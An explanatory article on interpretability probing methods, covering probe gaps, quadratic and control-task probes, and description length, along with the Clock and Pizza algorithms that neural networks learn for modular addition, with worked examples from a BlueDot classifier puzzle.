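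The linear part of the probe can move the centre of this pattern. Along an eigenvector q, the score reaches its maximum or minimum at −wᵀq/(2λ), which is zero only if w has no component along q. The size of an eigenvalue also depends on the units, since multiplying a coordinate by 10 divides its eigenvalue by 100. A large eigenvalue therefore matters little if the activations hardly vary in that direction. The safest check is to score each eigenvector on its own.

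A full quadratic probe on n coordinates has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 weights, which is 45 for 8 coordinates, 2,145 for 64 and 131,841 for 512. Researchers therefore often first reduce the activation to its leading principal components, the directions along which it varies most.

### The "country" feature in the BlueDot puzzle

In 2026, BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, released a small text classifier as a puzzle. A sentence encoder turns a short text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer network uses them to answer eight yes-or-no questions. These cover whether the text mentions a number, colour, food, country, person or body part, whether it is a question, and what sentiment it expresses. The classifier answers each question correctly more than 95% of the time. Solvers had to find the one feature that the second hidden layer, which has 64 activations, doesn't store linearly, and work out how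 the layer stores it.

One solver trained a linear probe and a small neural network for each feature. For seven features, the linear probe's AUC was at least 0.995 and the neural network's was within 0.001 of it. For "country", the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487 and the neural network had an AUC of 0.987.

The solver first tested whether the "country" label was a combination of two other labels, in which case the network wouldn't need to store it separately. The solver compared "country" with the XOR, AND and OR of each of the 21 pairs of other labels. The best of these 63 combinations matched "country" on only 51.2% of texts, so the solver rejected this idea.

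A plot of the leading principal components then showed texts about countries near the centre and the others further out. To test this, the solver assigned each text to the class with the nearer average activation, which was right 49.5% of the time. The solver concluded that the country texts have no common centre, but the result doesn't show that. The points equally far from two averages form a flat boundary, so this method is a linear classifier, like the probe that had already failed. It would also fail if the country texts formed a ball inside a shell of other texts, even though they would then have a common centre.

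The length of the activation was more informative. Ranking texts by activation length, shortest first, gave an AUC of 0.79, as texts about countries tended to have shorter activations. So distance from the centre mattered, but apparently more in some directions than in others, which a quadratic probe can capture. A quadratic probe fitted to eight principal components reached an AUC of 0.973. The AUC was 0.86 with two components and 0.99 with about twelve.

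Seven of the eight eigenvalues were negative. The largest in magnitude, −8.47, was more than three times the size of the next, and distance from zero along its eigenvector gave an AUC of 0.944 by itself. The solver measured the cosine similarity between this eigenvector and the linear probe directions for the other seven features. It was 0.87 for "food" and below 0.4 in absolute value for the rest. The squared projection onto the "food" direction alone predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976, about as well as the full quadratic probe. Texts about food lie on the positive side of this axis, while texts about a country lie close to zero on either side.

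A second solver described "country" as an XOR with "food". This solver found the direction that separates country texts from other texts with the same food label. The solver then multiplied each text's position along that direction by 1 if the text mentioned food and by −1 if it didn't. A linear probe's accuracy for "country" then rose from 43% to 93%.

The first solver seems to have ruled out XOR only as a combination of two other labels, while the second claims that the layer stores the XOR of "country" itself with "food". Both descriptions fit the same arrangement. If f is 1 when a text mentions food and −1 when it doesn't, and c is defined the same way for countries, then the product fc represents their XOR. The position on the axis could be x = 2f − fc, in which case the layer adds food and the XOR along one direction.

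| Text mentions | f | c | x | x² | fx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| food only | 1 | −1 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| food and a country | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a country only | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| neither | −1 | −1 | −3 | 9 | 3 |

The first solver's square equals 5 − 4c, and the second solver's product with the food label equals 2 − c. Both are linear in c, so a linear probe can read "country" from either one.

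The XOR description suggests also training a linear probe for "food or a country, but not both". This probe would fail on the single axis in the table, because the two answers alternate along it, but it might succeed using the layer's other dimensions. If it did, this would be another case like Othello, where the layer stores a different label linearly.

The puzzle gives little support for the first solver's suggestion that the network put two features on one axis to save space. The layer has 64 dimensions and only eight known features, so each feature could have had its own direction. The second solver's linear probes for "country" were 99% accurate at the layer before and 96% accurate at the layer after, and it would be odd for a network short of space to rearrange a feature for only one layer. BlueDot may have trained the model to use this arrangement so that the puzzle would have an answer,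 and the solvers' analyses can't show whether an ordinary classifier would learn it.

### What a probe gap cannot show

The classifier's own later layers recover the "country" feature, so the probe didn't simply compute the labels itself. Often there is no such check, and a strong probe may compute a property that the network never computes. For example, a layer in a modular addition network may hold a and b but not yet have combined them. A large enough neural network, used as a probe, could learn to compute (a + b) mod p from these activations. A linear probe couldn't, so there would be a large probe gap for a variable that the network hasn't computed yet. Testing on held-out pairs wouldn't expose the problem, because the nonlinear probe would have learned a rule that works on those pairs too.

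Superposition can also produce a probe gap, because a linear probe may fail to read features that a layer stores linearly. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, which means that a layer stores features linearly, from linear accessibility, which means that a linear probe can read them. For example, suppose a layer with two activations stores five yes-or-no features along directions 72° apart, like the corners of a pentagon, and at most two features are present at once. The 16 possible combinations all give different activations, so a nonlinear probe can recover every feature, but a linear probe cannot.

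No linear probe can recover even one of these features without error. For example, feature 1 can occur with either feature 3 or feature 4, whose directions point furthest away from its own. The midpoint between those two activations lies 0.19 along feature 1's direction. The activation is at 0 when no features are present, and at 0.62 along the same direction when features 2 and 5 are. The midpoint of two activations with feature 1 therefore lies between two activations without it, so no flat boundary can separate the activations with feature 1 from those without it.

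A linear probe along feature 1's direction still has an AUC of 0.89 if all 16 combinations are equally common. The "country" probe had an AUC near 0.5, which looks more like XOR or distance from zero than like interference between features. This comparison is only a rough guide, because interference grows as more features become active.

Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes with an added threshold or ReLU (which replaces negative outputs with zero) need nearly as much width as plain linear ones. They also show that the best direction for reading a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that stores it. The cosine of 0.87 in the BlueDot puzzle measures how closely an eigenvector aligns with the direction that reads "food", but the layer may store "food" along a somewhat different direction.

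### Why 49 inputs prove nothing without held-out data

A linear probe on d activations can fit any labels at all on up to d + 1 inputs, as long as their activations are in general position. To see why, append a 1 to each activation, so that an input's activation becomes a vector of length d + 1. General position here means that none of these extended vectors is a weighted sum of the others. Fitting the labels y₁, …, y_n exactly requires

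wᵀh₁ + b = y₁, …, wᵀh_n + b = y_n.

These are n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights in w and the constant b). If the equations are independent and n is at most d + 1, a solution exists for any labels.

Addition modulo 7 has 49 input pairs. If a hidden layer has 128 activations in general position, a linear probe can fit any of the 2⁴⁹ ways to label those pairs yes or no. A perfect score on all 49 is therefore no evidence of what the layer stores. If the researcher instead trains the probe on 39 pairs and tests it on the other 10, random labels will give about 50% accuracy on average, so a much higher score is informative. Ten pairs give a noisy estimate, so repeating this with many different splits is better.

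A layer's width can overstate how flexible a linear probe is, because activations often occupy fewer dimensions than the layer has. If a layer only adds a vector for a to a vector for b, all 49 activations lie in a flat subspace of at most 12 dimensions, even if the layer has 128. A linear probe can then fit arbitrary labels on no more than 13 of them. A researcher should therefore report both the layer's width and the number of dimensions the activations span.

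For a quadratic probe, the number of weights replaces d + 1. A full quadratic probe on the BlueDot layer would have had 2,145 weights, so it could probably have fitted any labels on the 1,500 texts in the first solver's table of food and country labels. The version with eight components had only 45 weights.

### Random labels

Testing on held-out data rules out memorising individual inputs, but a probe can also memorise parts that many inputs share, such as words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task in new sentences only by recognising words and memorising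 their labels. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on real labels and by 21.6 points on random ones. Such a small gap on real labels isn't evidence that the feature is stored nonlinearly, since the network's greater ability to memorise could easily explain it. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Penalising large weights and using fewer training sentences also helped limit memorisation at some settings. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most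 popular way to limit probes at the time, but it didn't reliably help.

The random labels need to preserve whatever structure a probe might exploit. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, probed a network that plays the board game Hex for patterns that human players use. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way, which kept all the information but destroyed the patterns. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer. Activations from early positions in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe could have done well by recognising the position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUC exceeded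 the control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

To check a probe that predicts whether the answer to a modular addition is even, a researcher can give each of the p possible answers a random yes-or-no label and use that label for every pair with that answer. Giving each pair its own random label would be less useful, because every probe would score near chance on held-out pairs, however good it was at memorising answers.

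A probe's accuracy on random labels also depends on how easily it can recognise words from the activations. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a language model with random weights, accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially. A probe may therefore have low selectivity partly because the layer preserves word identity well. Hewitt and Liang suggested this as a reason why linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

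### Should a probe be weak?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) argues that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find. It treats probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property. Apart from sampling error, any probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the activation encoding the property.

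The argument is sound as a claim about how much information an activation contains, but that amount is uninteresting. Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that a network computes its activations from its input, so the activations can't contain more information about a property than the input does. They concluded that the field needed a proper definition of how *easy* information is to extract. A probe gap measures ease crudely, by comparing what two kinds of probe can extract from the same activations, and it only makes sense if both probes have limits.

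Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered a more systematic measure. A sender has the activations and their labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block takes log₂K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label that the probe gave probability ½ takes one bit, and one that it gave probability 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits. The total message is short if the probe can learn the rule from few examples.

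Description length separated real labels from random ones where accuracy ranked them the wrong way round. In ELMo's lowest layer, a neural network probe was 96.3% accurate on random labels and 93.7% on real parts of speech, but it took 302 kilobits to encode the random labels and 173 to encode the real ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on that layer. Accuracy gave the wrong result in eight of them, while description length was right in all ten. A researcher could compare linear, quadratic and neural network probes in the same way, since a nonlinear probe that needs thousands of examples to beat a linear one is weak evidence for a simple curved feature.

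Probing an untrained network is another control, which measures how much a probe can extract from the inputs and architecture without training the network. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's lowest layer with random ones, the probe's accuracy for parts of speech at the next layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the description length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. An untrained layer can preserve its input well enough for a nonlinear probe to compute the feature itself, so a probe gap in a trained network is stronger evidence of learning if the gap is much smaller in the untrained version.

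When a linear probe fails, a nonlinear probe can also be used to check whether it failed because it was limited to linear readouts. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe for a two-valued "depth" label scored 0.560 at one layer of a transformer, and a neural network with one hidden layer scored 0.525. The neural network's failure to do better makes the more familiar kinds of nonlinear storage less likely, but it can't rule out all of them, as the onion code shows.

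### An argument for polynomial probes

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tried to derive the right family of probes from a principle. They started with two networks that give identical output scores on every input. One network computes its scores from its last-layer activations h as Λh, and the other as Λ′h′, where Λ and Λ′ are output weight matrices. If the activations span all d dimensions and both matrices have rank d, h′ must be an invertible linear function of h. If the output layers also add constants, the activations may differ by a shift as well. An invertible linear map combined with a shift is called an affine change.

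Since the two networks behave identically, Lee and Kondor argued that if a probe can read a property in the first network, some probe from the same family should be able to read it in the second. Linear probes meet this requirement. A family that allows the product x₁x₂ but no squares doesn't, because rotating the coordinates by 45° turns that product into (u² − v²)/2. They also required the family to be simple, meaning that its members are weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions. They proved that, apart from the trivial family that always outputs zero, the only families that meet both requirements are polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes have degree 1 and quadratic probes have degree 2.

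It can be useful to measure the lowest degree a probe needs to read a feature. For XOR in 64 dimensions, a linear probe scored 0.501 and a quadratic probe scored 1.000. When 2N points around a circle alternated between two classes, probes of degree N − 1 were at chance and probes of degree N scored at least 0.985, for every N from 2 to 8. The eight alternating numbers in the previous section are the case N = 4, so reading their parity took a probe of degree four.

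Full quadratic probes easily overfit, so Lee and Kondor also tested a restricted form that multiplies two linear functions and adds a linear part. This covers XOR, and distance from zero if the two functions are the same, as with the "food" axis. They tested the probes on whether a subject and verb agree in number, using 60 scores from linear probes on the two words. In Pythia-410m, a small language model, the AUC was 0.755 for a linear probe, 0.872 for a full quadratic probe and 0.955 for the restricted one. The full quadratic probe had clearly overfitted, since its AUC on its training data was at least 0.995.

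The theorem gives a good reason to try quadratic probes early, but a weaker reason to avoid neural networks. A neural network probe meets the symmetry requirement, because its first layer can absorb any affine change. The theorem excludes it only by the definition of simplicity, because the sum of two networks is usually a larger network. The restricted quadratic probes fail that definition for a similar reason. Lee and Kondor proved the symmetry only for the last layer and noted that earlier layers may have different symmetries. The BlueDot feature and most others of interest are in earlier layers. Reducing activations to principal components also breaks the symmetry, because stretching one direction changes which components come first.

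### What a successful linear probe shows

A linear probe's success also doesn't establish by itself that a representation is linear. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a wide enough layer of random nonlinear functions lets a linear probe read almost any smooth property of the input. This applies to held-out inputs too, unlike the d + 1 argument.

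The demonstration used a small network whose inputs were computed from two known numbers through 256 random cosine functions. Even before training, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly from a layer of about 100 activations. The regression was then reversed to predict the activations from the two numbers. At width 1,024, this explained about 20% of the variance in the untrained network, 78% in a network trained to report the numbers, and 99% in one whose training also penalised large weights. Linear probes predicting the numbers from the activations had scored almost perfectly on all three networks.

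Kutluozen and colleagues call this measure reverse predictivity. They also test whether the directions of greatest variance are linear functions of the known factors, and whether a probe trained in one setting works in another. They applied all three tests to DINOv3, a vision model, using drawn scenes with known object positions. Linear probes explained 88% of the variance in position for the trained model and 33% for an untrained version, though a better-tuned probe raised the untrained figure to 66%. In the reverse direction, the positions explained 18% of the variance in the trained model's activations and 2% in the untrained model's.

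Probes trained on one drawing style also worked partly on the other. When the style changed, the average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained one. The trained model's higher correlations show that training had produced more than a rich set of random features, but position accounted for only a small part of the activation.

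Reverse predictivity sets a much higher standard than the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis requires a feature to have a direction, but not to account for most of the variance. In a layer that stores thousands of features, a few of them can't account for most of the variance, so even a perfectly linear feature may score low. Kutluozen and colleagues partly correct for this by comparing each score with the highest that any linear arrangement of the same factors could reach, but they acknowledge that features in superposition, or on directions with little variance, still score low. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models had better linear probes and lower reverse predictivity, as one would expect if they simply store more features.

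A low reverse predictivity score doesn't refute linear storage, but it shows how much of the activation the probe leaves unexplained. Testing whether the network uses the direction that a probe finds requires interventions, which have a similar problem if the map used to locate a variable is too flexible. Reverse predictivity is easier to interpret in a modular addition network, because a researcher can list every variable in a proposed algorithm and measure how much of the activation they explain together.

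## The algorithms networks learn for modular addition

Researchers have described two main algorithms in networks trained on modular addition, the Clock and the Pizza. Both place each number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. Adding 1 to a moves the point by k/p of a full turn. Adding p brings it back to its starting point, so the network needs no separate step to take the remainder.

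The network then has to turn the points for a and b into the point for a + b. Since no linear model can add modulo p, this requires a nonlinear step. For this step, the Clock algorithm multiplies coordinates and the Pizza algorithm takes absolute values.

### The Clock algorithm

The Clock adds the two angles using standard identities:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

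It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc.

For any given c, cos wc and sin wc are constants, so the output layer can store them as weights and this last step is linear. If p is prime, the score is 1 for the correct answer and less than 1 for every other answer.

Take 3 + 5 mod 7 with k = 1, so that w is 51.4°. The number 3 is at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97). The identities give

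cos 8w = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62

sin 8w = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) ≈ 0.78,

and (0.62, 0.78) is the point for 1, the correct answer. Adding the scores from several frequencies makes the answer clearer.

| Frequency | c = 1 | c = 0 or 2 | c = 3 or 6 | c = 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
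| Sum | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer leads by 0.38, and summing over all three frequencies increases the lead to 3.5. Summing matters more when p is large. With p = 113, a single frequency gives a lead of only 0.0015, because neighbouring points on the circle are 3.2° apart.

### Evidence for the Clock

Nanda and colleagues reported this algorithm in their transformer with p = 113 and called it Fourier multiplication. The network gives each number a learned embedding of length 128. Four attention heads combine the two embeddings, and a hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes the result.

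Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had much weight in the embeddings, and later layers used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If these five are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, made up almost all of the weights from the hidden layer to the answer scores. Along each direction, cos w(a + b) or sin w(a + b) explained 93–98% of the variance in the hidden layer's activations.

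Interventions supported this account. When Nanda and colleagues kept only those ten directions in the hidden layer, the network's loss (its average error) fell by half. When they removed only those directions, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 it would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

This is strong evidence about what the hidden layer produces, but weaker evidence about how. They also found that a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. The formulas include the products that the Clock requires, but they describe each neuron's output without showing that attention or any other part of the network multiplied the coordinates.

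### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described an algorithm that needs no multiplication. It starts from the midpoint of the two points:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

Averaging is linear, so this step is easy for a network. The midpoint lies on the line at angle w(a + b)/2, which is half the angle the Clock computes. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|.

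The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, but not always on the same side. With p = 7 and k = 1, both 0 + 1 and 3 + 5 have the answer 1, but their midpoints lie at 26° and 206°. The network therefore has to ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. The regions closest to each line look like pairs of opposite pizza slices, which gives the algorithm its name.

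Doubling the angle solves this problem, because 2 × 26° and 2 × 206° differ by a full turn. Absolute values can do this approximately, since |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. If the midpoint is (x, y), then

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b)

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| sin w(a + b).

Multiplying these by the constants cos wc and sin wc and adding gives the Pizza's score,

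|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The factor remains because halving a number also halves its absolute value. A midpoint near the centre therefore gives small scores for every answer.

For 3 + 5 mod 7 at k = 1, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.27) and the factor is 0.62. The two expressions with absolute values give the point (0.29, 0.38), at an angle of 53°, which is close to the correct answer's 51.4°.

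The Pizza algorithm fails when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both pairs have the same midpoint, the centre. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but with p = 59 the factor can still be as low as 0.03.

Using several frequencies helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is further from opposite on others. For 3 + 5 mod 7, the factor is 0.62 at k = 1, 0.22 at k = 2 and 0.90 at k = 3.

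| Frequency | c = 1 | c = 0 or 2 | c = 3 or 6 | c = 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 0.39 | −0.14 | −0.56 |
| k = 2 | 0.22 | −0.05 | −0.20 | 0.14 |
| k = 3 | 0.90 | −0.81 | 0.56 | −0.20 |
| Sum | 1.75 | −0.47 | 0.22 | −0.62 |

The correct answer still wins clearly, but two wrong answers, 3 and 6, now score higher than the rest. They are the remainders of 5 + 5 and 3 + 3. He and colleagues show why this happens in networks whose neurons square their input. Squaring the factor as well gives

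cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos w(a + b − c) = ½ cos w(a + b − c) + ¼ cos w(2a − c) + ¼ cos w(2b − c).

Adding all the frequencies therefore produces a peak at the correct answer and false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. In this version, the correct peak is p/8 higher than the false ones, and larger weights can widen this gap.

### Telling Clock from Pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer with p = 59. The first was a standard transformer, in which attention weights depend on the input and multiply other input-dependent quantities, so attention can provide the products that the Clock needs. In the second, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value, so the attention layer could only add. Both kinds usually learned circular embeddings, and Zhong and colleagues used two measures to compare the models.

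Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the score for an answer c responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. It is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the score with respect to the two embeddings, averaged over many combinations of a, b and c. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so its similarity is 1. For the Clock at a single frequency, the similarity is cos w(a − b), which averages to zero over all pairs.

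Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's score depends on a − b. To calculate it, Zhong and colleagues took the standard deviation of this score among pairs with the same difference, averaged it over all differences, and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. The Pizza's distance irrelevance should be near 0, because its factor depends only on a − b. A perfect Clock would give every correct answer the same score, making the ratio 0/0. The measure works for real Clocks only because they have small errors, which mostly don't depend on a − b.

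| Measure | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with the three main circles only | 91.4% | 100% |

Elsewhere, they gave the accuracy in the bottom left of the table as 99.7%. With only one circle left, the constant-attention network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza's factor predicts. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. On both measures, the standard network looked more like a Clock, but its gradient symmetricity of 33% is well above the pure Clock formula's average of zero.

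To test what determines which of the two algorithms a network learns, Zhong and colleagues replaced the attention weights M with αM + (1 − α)J, where J is a matrix of ones. Attention is standard when α is 1 and constant when α is 0. Networks learned Pizzas at low α and Clocks at high α, and wider networks switched at a higher α. The researchers suggested that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than attention, since each attention weight remains a single number.

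These comparisons left out most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy had circular embeddings by their fairly strict test, and the share was 6–12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left these for future work.

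### The hidden layer as an integral

Zhong and colleagues' formula with absolute values shows how a network could double the angle, but their networks used a more complicated version. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers with constant attention and p = 59, and explained what all the neurons do together. Most hidden neurons responded mainly to one frequency w. For a neuron with phase φ, the input was proportional to cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ) and the weight for answer c was proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), so the output phase was twice the input phase.

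If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates an integral over one full turn:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c).

To see why, let θ = w(a + b)/2 + φ. The first term becomes ReLU(cos θ), and the second becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)). Expanding the second term gives a cos 2θ part and a sin 2θ part. The sine part cancels because ReLU(cos θ) is the same for θ and −θ. The cosine part leaves cos w(a + b − c) multiplied by the integral of ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ, which is ⅔.

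Each neuron acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. This comparison leaves out the midpoint's distance from the centre, which multiplies every neuron's input and gives the usual Pizza factor. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3–5%. They also proved error bounds of 48–70% from the weights alone. These bounds are loose but provide a stronger kind of evidence because they hold for all inputs.

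The account fits most of the other networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. These 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, and the errors were below 10% for 295 of those frequencies.

### Doubled frequencies and the missing factor

The Clock formula fitted these networks' answer scores better than the Pizza formula did, although the networks should have been Pizzas. In the main network, the Clock formula had an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the Pizza formula. Yip and colleagues explained this by splitting ReLU(x) into the sum |x|/2 + x/2.

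The |x| part alone behaved like a Pizza, with an R² of 0.99 for the Pizza formula and 0.85 for the Clock formula. An experiment by He and colleagues also suggests that this part is essential. They replaced ReLU with other functions in a two-layer network that had been trained with ReLU on addition modulo 23. The network's accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but with x or x³ it fell to about 4%, which is no better than guessing.

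The x/2 part repairs the Pizza's weakness. About 84% of neurons also responded weakly to twice their main frequency. The midpoint of a and b on a circle with doubled frequency is

cos w(a − b) · (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)).

This is already at the angle w(a + b), so the network doesn't need to double it. The phases that Yip and colleagues measured make its contribution to the score negative:

−cos w(a − b) cos w(a + b − c).

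When a and b are opposite on the original circle, cos w(a − b) is −1, so this term raises the correct answer's score where the Pizza's factor is zero. If the term has strength r relative to the Pizza's score, the combined factor is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| − r cos w(a − b).

The Pizza algorithm's factor ranges from 0 to 1. With r = 0.42, the combined factor stays between 0.42 and 0.72 for every pair, so the score depends only weakly on a − b. The Clock formula therefore fits well even though the network never multiplied the two inputs.

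The same term can be written as −½[cos w(2a − c) + cos w(2b − c)], so it also lowers the false peaks at 2a and 2b. The linear part of ReLU can produce it because it is the sum of a term for a and a term for b.

Zhong and colleagues had already seen circles with doubled frequencies and called them "accompanying pizzas". They thought these circles mattered little to the final predictions, because the circles alone gave only 16.7% accuracy. Both findings can be true, because several main circles combined already produce mostly correct answers, so the repair can change the scores a great deal without changing many predictions. But the repair makes distance irrelevance less reliable for identifying a Clock, because a well-repaired Pizza could also have high distance irrelevance.

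### Do all networks use one algorithm?

Two recent papers argue that Clock and Pizza networks have something more basic in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies that any whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders on division by 7 and 13. For instance, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and only one number is in both sets.

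A prime p has no smaller factors to divide by, but each frequency can still narrow the answer approximately. In the Clock table for 3 + 5 mod 7, k = 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2; k = 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5; and k = 3 gives them to 1, 3 and 6. Only 1, the correct answer, is in all three sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets, and describe both Clock and Pizza as ways to combine them.

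Their theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it adds Clock scores at m randomly chosen frequencies. The correct answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With p = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, six frequencies are enough, close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. Doubling p adds only about 0.6 to the bound. When McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks on many different moduli, the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, but networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding used nearly every available frequency.

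This seems to describe correctly what the algorithms share, but it doesn't show that they are the same in detail. The paper compares the relationship to breadth-first search, which a programmer can implement with different data structures.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a more specific claim, about the geometry of the hidden layer's inputs. They start from "simple neurons", whose input before ReLU is

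cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R).

If φ_L equals φ_R in every neuron, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency depend only on the sum of the two points, so they lie on the Pizza's disc. If the two phases vary independently, the inputs form a torus (a doughnut-shaped surface) in four dimensions, which keeps the angles of a and b separate. Neither case gives the Clock's circle, where all pairs with the same answer map to the same point.

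Re-examining two published networks from Zhong and colleagues, a Clock and a Pizza, showed that in both, the inputs to hidden neurons sharing a frequency formed a disc, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance. In both networks, these neurons were also most active when a and b were close together, a pattern that was supposed to distinguish Pizzas from Clocks. A network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added formed a torus.

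They recorded which pair of inputs most activated each neuron in hundreds of newly trained networks. They then compared the distributions of these pairs using maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The discrepancy was about 0.02–0.03 between standard-attention and constant-attention networks, and 0.17–0.21 between either kind and the networks with side-by-side embeddings.

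### How Clock and Pizza still differ

The theorem can't rule out the Clock by itself, because it assumes simple neurons, whose input is a term for a plus a term for b, with no products. The case against the Clock depends on how well simple neurons describe trained networks. The disc in the published Clock network suggests that they describe that network well, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found some neurons in standard-attention networks with an extra term that depends on a + b. The researchers describe attention as a weak nonlinearity that supplies some of the multiplication.

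When they recalculated gradient symmetricity over all combinations of a, b and c, the distance between standard-attention and constant-attention networks was 0.775, far above the distances based on neuron activity. Some individual networks still overlapped, so neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures always separates the two kinds. But a difference this large is hard to reconcile with the claim that the networks do nearly the same thing in every respect.

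A linear probe on the hidden layer's input should give different results for the two algorithms. In a pure Clock, the network has already computed cos w(a + b) at that point, so a linear probe can read it. In a pure Pizza, any weighted sum of the input is a function of a plus a function of b. For each value of a, cos w(a + b) averages to zero over all b, and the same holds with a and b exchanged. This makes cos w(a + b) uncorrelated with every such sum, so a linear probe fitted to all pairs (a, b) would explain none of its variance. After the hidden layer, a linear probe should succeed for both algorithms, apart from errors caused by the Pizza's factor.

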